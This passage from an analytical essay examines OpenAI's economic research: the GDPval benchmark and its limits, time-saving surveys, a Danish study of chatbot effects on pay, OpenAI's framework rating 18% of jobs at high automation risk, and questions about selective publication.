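The savings grow if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 then makes the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. They assume that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, further attempts at the ones it fails only add review time. They think their method underestimates the savings, because a professional would explain what went wrong and would get faster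 at reviewing.

The required quality makes a larger difference. The formula treats any work that loses to the professional's as useless. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and the rest usable or better than the professional's. If a firm redid only the bad and catastrophic work, it would redo about 18% of all tasks, and the professional would be about 2.2 times faster under the formula. However, the formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious mistake, and it leaves out the cost of a missed one. Experts rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, meaning it would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it. One such error could easily cost more than the $54 that GPT-5 saves on an average task.

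### From a score to the economy

Despite its name, GDPval doesn't measure a share of GDP. Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers, regardless of how much each group earns. The published tasks also cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the paper counts, or 14%. A win-or-tie rate of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 47.6% of the work in these occupations, let alone in the economy.

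Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval excludes physical work, tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, and anything that requires communication between people. The included tasks come with full instructions, and the model gets no feedback on a draft. In practice, as OpenAI notes, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach.

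In one experiment on this problem, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files or how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. Both results suggest that the scores overstate how well these models would have handled a whole project, in which the worker has to find out what is needed.

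OpenAI acknowledges that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down. According to Business Ghana, Chatterji said that workers could use the models to offload some of their work and "do potentially higher value things". That depends on whether employers have such work to give them, which GDPval's comparisons of two documents don't measure.

Outside critics have also objected to how OpenAI chose the occupations. In *GDPx*, a post from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from the few fields where the best models bring the largest returns. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% on it. In a later post,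 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

This is a good argument for anyone who wants to track the strongest models or forecast AI companies' sales. It is a weaker objection to using GDPval for questions about work in general, because GDPx omits industries that employ millions of people. GDPval's coverage is already too narrow for those questions, and GDPx's is narrower still.

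Companies can also train models for a test. OpenAI reported that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and the score rose. The 220 published tasks have been available to every developer since September 2025. In Zhu's work on AI prices, leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, barely changed the ranking of models. But it moved the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points, compared with an estimated fall of 0.73. A productivity estimate depends on how much better one model is than another, and a test can measure this poorly even when it ranks the models correctly.

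A comparison with the Remote Labor Index shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index* (2025) a month after GDPval. Their test gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, while Claude Opus 4.1 had just reached 47.6% on GDPval by a similar standard, so neither score can be taken as the overall share of professional work that AI could do in 2025.

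The low score also did not predict the following year's results. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Models can now match professionals on many complete projects, which is much stronger evidence of economic usefulness than matching them on self-contained tasks.

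Models still look less capable when tested on an organization's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On a benchmark of complex projects that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in July, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 56% on the rubric.

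### Do better scores predict more use?

If GDPval measures something that matters at work, people should turn to a new model most where its GDPval score improved most. OpenAI tested this in *The demand for frontier intelligence*, its December 2026 study of users on ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans. The study uses "frontier models" to mean OpenAI's large reasoning models. OpenAI released three families of them during the study period: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

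Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to frontier models per active user grew by a factor of 3.5, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models grew by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the increase therefore came from a shift toward the stronger models, whose share of requests grew by a factor of about 2.5. The shift is good evidence that business users found these models worth choosing, unless changes to the product's default settings or usage limits caused it.

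The researchers then compared 19 departments, such as engineering, sales and administration. Departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval tended to see faster growth in the share of use going to frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, which would account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments.

The correlation of 0.34 could also easily be luck, because it is based on only 19 departments. For a sample this small, a correlation must be about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If GDPval gains and usage growth were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.34, positive or negative, about 15% of the time. Newsroom America's summary gives no error range, but the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.69, which is compatible with a strong relationship or none.

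The true relationship might be stronger than 0.34, because each department's GDPval gain is estimated from a limited number of tasks, and random error in such estimates tends to pull a correlation toward zero. But a department whose score rose may also differ in other ways, such as having staff who are keener to try new tools. The OpenAI researchers conclude that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but leave out other influences.

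Any such forecast may also go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) describes an estimate, covering several leading AI companies, that a 10-point rise in model intelligence was associated with 20% more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% more at the end of 2025.

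## OpenAI's claims about productivity, jobs and policy

OpenAI's *AI in America*, known as the Economic Blueprint, is a 15-page set of requests to American policymakers, published in January 2025, eight months before the first usage study and GDPval. OpenAI asks the government to speed up permits for AI infrastructure in special economic zones, spend much more on power lines, and reduce investors' risk with purchase commitments and credit support. Under its proposals, AI companies that volunteer to work with federal agencies on testing their models would be exempt from state rules on the same risks, and developers could train models on publicly available information.

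OpenAI supports these requests by claiming that $175 billion in global funds is waiting for AI infrastructure projects, and will go to projects backed by China if the US doesn't act fast. It also claims that construction will create tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs. The page with both claims links only to an earlier OpenAI paper on infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't explain there how the $175 billion figure was calculated, or how many of the jobs would go to electricians who would otherwise work on other sites.

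The Blueprint is a list of policy proposals, as OpenAI (2025) called it at its release, and contains no data or analysis that a reader could check. *Star Spangled AI*, a critique from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the proposals would bring a lot of business to OpenAI and its competitors. That doesn't make them wrong, but a legislator would want a second source for the $175 billion figure.

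OpenAI followed the Blueprint with a workforce plan in October 2025. The latest successor, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), focuses more on sharing AI's gains. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund and fast-response safety-net programs among the document's ideas. The Decoder also reports higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". How much a wealth fund could pay out would depend on how much AI adds to profits, which is hard to estimate from OpenAI's published productivity claims.

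### Time savings by workers' own estimates

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a note on productivity by Chatterji's team. According to the announcement, ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day. Both figures come from other organizations' surveys, which support narrower claims.

The teacher figure comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), which surveyed 2,232 public school teachers from a nationally representative panel (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). Teachers estimated to the half-hour how much time AI saved or added on each task, and Gallup summed their answers. The average of 5.9 hours covers only the 32% of teachers who used AI at least weekly. Monthly users estimated 2.9 hours, and 40% of teachers used no AI at all. The average across all teachers is therefore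 between 1.9 and 2.7 hours, depending on how much the less frequent users saved. Gallup also asked about AI tools in general, including adaptive learning systems, so the survey doesn't show that the savings came from ChatGPT alone.

The Pennsylvania figure comes from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). The state gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees who volunteered, and 136 of them gave feedback. In an exit survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. The state warns that the participants didn't represent its workforce, and that people who stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. If the 35 minutes covered all the assisted work, participants did 130 minutes of work in 35, nearly four times as fast. But they also had to edit what ChatGPT produced, and some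 may not have subtracted that time from their estimated savings.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) draws on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organizations. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise credited AI with saving them 40 to 60 minutes per active day, presumably meaning a day on which they used it. OpenAI left out the word "active" in the report's list of key findings. The omission matters because someone who uses ChatGPT two days a week and saves 50 minutes each time averages only 20 minutes saved per working day. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the organizations or the workers.

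For all three estimates, respondents had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, which is hard for a task that varies from week to week. None of the estimates comes from comparing users with similar people who had no AI.

The surveys also provide little information about how people used the time they saved. Some teachers told Gallup that they gave students better feedback or went home earlier. Going home earlier benefits teachers but doesn't improve their students' lessons. Pennsylvania's report contains a few concrete results, such as employees using ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 IT policies into 34, but no overall account of how employees used the saved time.

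The enterprise report's case studies come closer to measuring results. In experiments at the job site Indeed, AI-written explanations of why a job suited someone increased the number of applications started by 20%, and interviews and hires by 13%, compared with traditional matching. The retailer Lowe's reports that online shoppers are more than twice as likely to buy when they use its AI assistant. This is weaker evidence because shoppers who ask about a product may already be more interested in buying it.

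### Pay and hours in Denmark

Government records allow a much better test. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

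They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among chatbot users with the change among similar nonusers:

effect = (users after − users before) − (nonusers after − nonusers before)

If users' pay rose by 7% and nonusers' pay by 6%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. Comparing changes in pay instead of levels removes lasting differences between the groups, such as users having always earned more. The method assumes that without chatbots, pay in both groups would have grown at the same rate. To test this assumption, the economists checked whether pay in the two groups was already growing at different rates before ChatGPT.

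Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates of the effects on pay and hours center on zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. The researchers also found no effect among daily users, among workers who reported large productivity gains, or in any single occupation. Employment of early-career workers fell in exposed occupations, as it has in the US, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline.

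These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots save workers a lot of time and raise their pay as a result. Fifty minutes is about 10% of an eight-hour day, so if people who saved that much every day had received even a quarter of its value, their pay would have risen by about 2.5%. The typical Danish user probably saved less. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them and provided training, only 19% of users reported saving more than an hour a day.

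Among Danish users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Employers may have received more work for the same pay, but the Danish study can't test this because its data on company finances end in 2022. Some workers may also have gained by changing occupation, which chatbot users did more often. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers, though people often change jobs because the new one pays more.

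The pay records stop in 2024, before agents could do hours of work from a single instruction. The method would also miss any effect that was the same for users and nonusers, such as lower pay across a whole occupation. The study is strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on users' pay, but much weaker evidence about AI in 2026.

### How 18% of jobs came to count as high risk

In April 2026 OpenAI published an estimate of which jobs AI may affect first. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, starts with exposure, the share of an occupation's working time that goes to tasks a language model could affect. Court reporters score very high on exposure, but in most jurisdictions a person must legally certify each transcript. Richmond, an economist on Chatterji's team, therefore sorts 921 occupations by asking three questions in turn:

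1. Can AI do much of the work? If not, Richmond expects less immediate change.
2. Would using AI reduce the number of workers needed? If not, the job may grow.
3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement? If not, the job will probably reorganize around what people still have to do. If so, it is at high risk of automation.

The answer to the second question depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose AI reduces both the labor needed per unit of output and the price per unit by 10%. With an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more, and employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.4, they buy 4% more, and employment falls by 6.4% (1.04 × 0.90 = 0.936).

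Economists haven't measured elasticities for most occupations, so Richmond had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models estimate them from job descriptions. Richmond also used GPT-5.4 to assess whether each job needs a person for legal, relational or physical reasons. Richmond describes the elasticities as largely consistent with published research, but the match is loose. For teachers, the estimates ranged from −0.3 to −0.45, while a study in Wisconsin found −0.72.

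| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The high-risk group, which includes data-entry clerks and bookkeepers, accounts for 18% of American jobs, or roughly 27 million. Richmond writes that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts", and the study does not estimate how many people in these occupations will lose their jobs.

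Richmond cites ChatGPT usage as evidence for these groups. Realized exposure compares each task's share of work messages with its share of working time in the economy. Like other measures based on chat shares, it doesn't reflect how much people use AI overall. The 23.8% therefore doesn't mean that workers in high-risk jobs use AI for 23.8% of their time, although Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) treats it as a measure of how much those workers use AI. Richmond had no information about any user's occupation.

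Realized exposure is also almost the same for the jobs most at risk (23.8%) and those that may grow (22.7%). The framework mainly adds to exposure by separating these two groups, and the usage data don't help with that. The data may not be an independent check either, because Richmond's appendix and the World Bank's *ECA Talk AI Jobs Transition Framework* (2026) both include observed usage among the measures used to sort jobs.

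The unemployment figures are some evidence against rapid displacement, since unemployment rose most in the jobs least exposed to AI. But those jobs differ from office work in many other ways. Richmond also groups unemployed people by their last job, which leaves out graduates who have never had one.

The 18% figure would be lower if Richmond counted a job as needing a person merely because customers prefer one, since customer service representatives would then leave the high-risk group. More elastic demand would also lower it, by moving some jobs into the group that may grow. Looser licensing rules or better robots could raise it by moving jobs out of the group that will reorganize. Newer exposure ratings could also raise it, because the current ones date from 2023. The figure also depends on an economy's mix of jobs, and it was about 14% when OpenAI applied the framework to the European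 Union.

The boundaries between the groups aren't firm. Axios gives software developers as an example of jobs that could grow, but OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published nine days later, lists them among the jobs likely to reorganize. Richmond gives no margin of error for the 18% and leaves robustness checks to a later appendix.

### Chatterji's explanation

Chatterji told Nextgov in 2025 that AI currently complements workers more than it replaces them. OpenAI (2025) similarly stated in its workforce plan that October that AI's biggest impact so far had been helping people improve their work. Chatterji told Axios how this could continue as AI improves, using code as an example: "you produce more of something, and more people might demand it". In the foreword to Richmond's study, he warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact".

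OpenAI's records can't establish whether AI complements workers, because that requires comparing employment and pay at firms that adopt AI with those at similar firms that don't. OpenAI could try to link its business accounts to payroll records, much as Humlum and Vestergaard did with their survey.

Chatterji also argues that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure" to predict near-term disruption, a line from the jobs study that Kollmeyer quotes in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. ChatGPT records show that people use AI much more for some exposed tasks than for others, so exposure is a poor predictor of how much people use AI for a task. Employment data are needed to test whether it is also a poor predictor of job losses.

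His third argument is that the way people use AI limits its benefits. In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he describes employees who give AI tasks that are too small, such as a simple search, or far too big. "There's a difference between what our models can do and how people use them," he said. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that AI may not be ready for use everywhere, and that wider use would mainly benefit OpenAI.

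OpenAI is well placed to test this argument. Its enterprise report found that 19% of monthly users had never tried the data analysis tool. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's unit of usage, as those who reported saving none. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably use it more and save more time anyway. OpenAI could avoid this problem by offering training to a random half of its business customers and comparing how much work each half finished. The Danish results are a reason for caution, because workers whose employers encouraged chatbots used them more and reported larger benefits, but their pay didn't rise.

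### Who decides what OpenAI publishes

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the usage study, had left OpenAI that September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and working as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had left.

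Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane signed the Economic Blueprint's foreword. OpenAI published its July 2025 productivity claims and its summary of the jobs framework under the heading "Global Affairs".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that the point about hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", and that OpenAI is "expected to take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. The principle is reasonable, since a company whose product displaces workers should arguably do more than publish a paper about it. But a manager could also use it to justify withholding a finding until the company has a remedy to announce.

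OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's work covers disruptions as well as benefits. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a paper that OpenAI blocked. Four months after WIRED's article, OpenAI published Richmond's estimate that 18% of jobs face higher risk. A company trying to hide all bad news would be unlikely to publish that estimate, but the team's growth doesn't rule out selective publication.

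Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, writing that OpenAI's work was reviewed from so many angles that it was hard to publish on every important topic. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which included a group of economic researchers, and moving its staff elsewhere. Many companies review research before publication, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI's review removes or delays.

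Outside co-authors provide some protection against bias. Deming, the usage study's outside co-author, later helped write the survey paper that found serious problems with chat records. But OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the Codex paper. OpenAI also has three economists in residence, professors who work on the team part-time, including Avinash Collis, whose estimate of consumer surplus the usage study cited. Visiting graduate students contribute too, including Caroline Chin, who wrote *Work at the Frontier* with Richmond.

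OpenAI also supports outside projects through its Economic Research Exchange. The first group includes Anders Humlum, who worked on the Danish study, so OpenAI doesn't exclude economists with unflattering results. But a researcher who needs the company's help for the next paper has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a year-long collaboration between Chatterji and two outside economists, Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute. It planned to base their work at a Washington center that would also host training sessions and product demonstrations.

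Public data and outside co-authors are most useful for catching errors in what OpenAI publishes. The teacher claim contains an error that anyone can confirm without knowing OpenAI's motives, because the six hours in Gallup's report apply to weekly users of any AI tool.

Cunningham's warning raises the possibility that OpenAI publishes selectively, which can mislead readers even if every published study is sound. Suppose AI has no effect on pay, and 20 careful studies each estimate the effect with a standard error of two percentage points. About half the estimates will be positive by chance. If a company publishes only those, their average will be about 1.6 percentage points, and rechecking the individual papers will not reveal the bias.

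A company can reduce this kind of bias by committing to publish a measure before it knows the result. OpenAI does this to some extent by releasing Signals regularly, and Richmond plans to keep updating realized exposure from the same baseline. Outsiders would notice if either series stopped. But both series track usage, and OpenAI would have the most reason to hold back results about jobs and pay.
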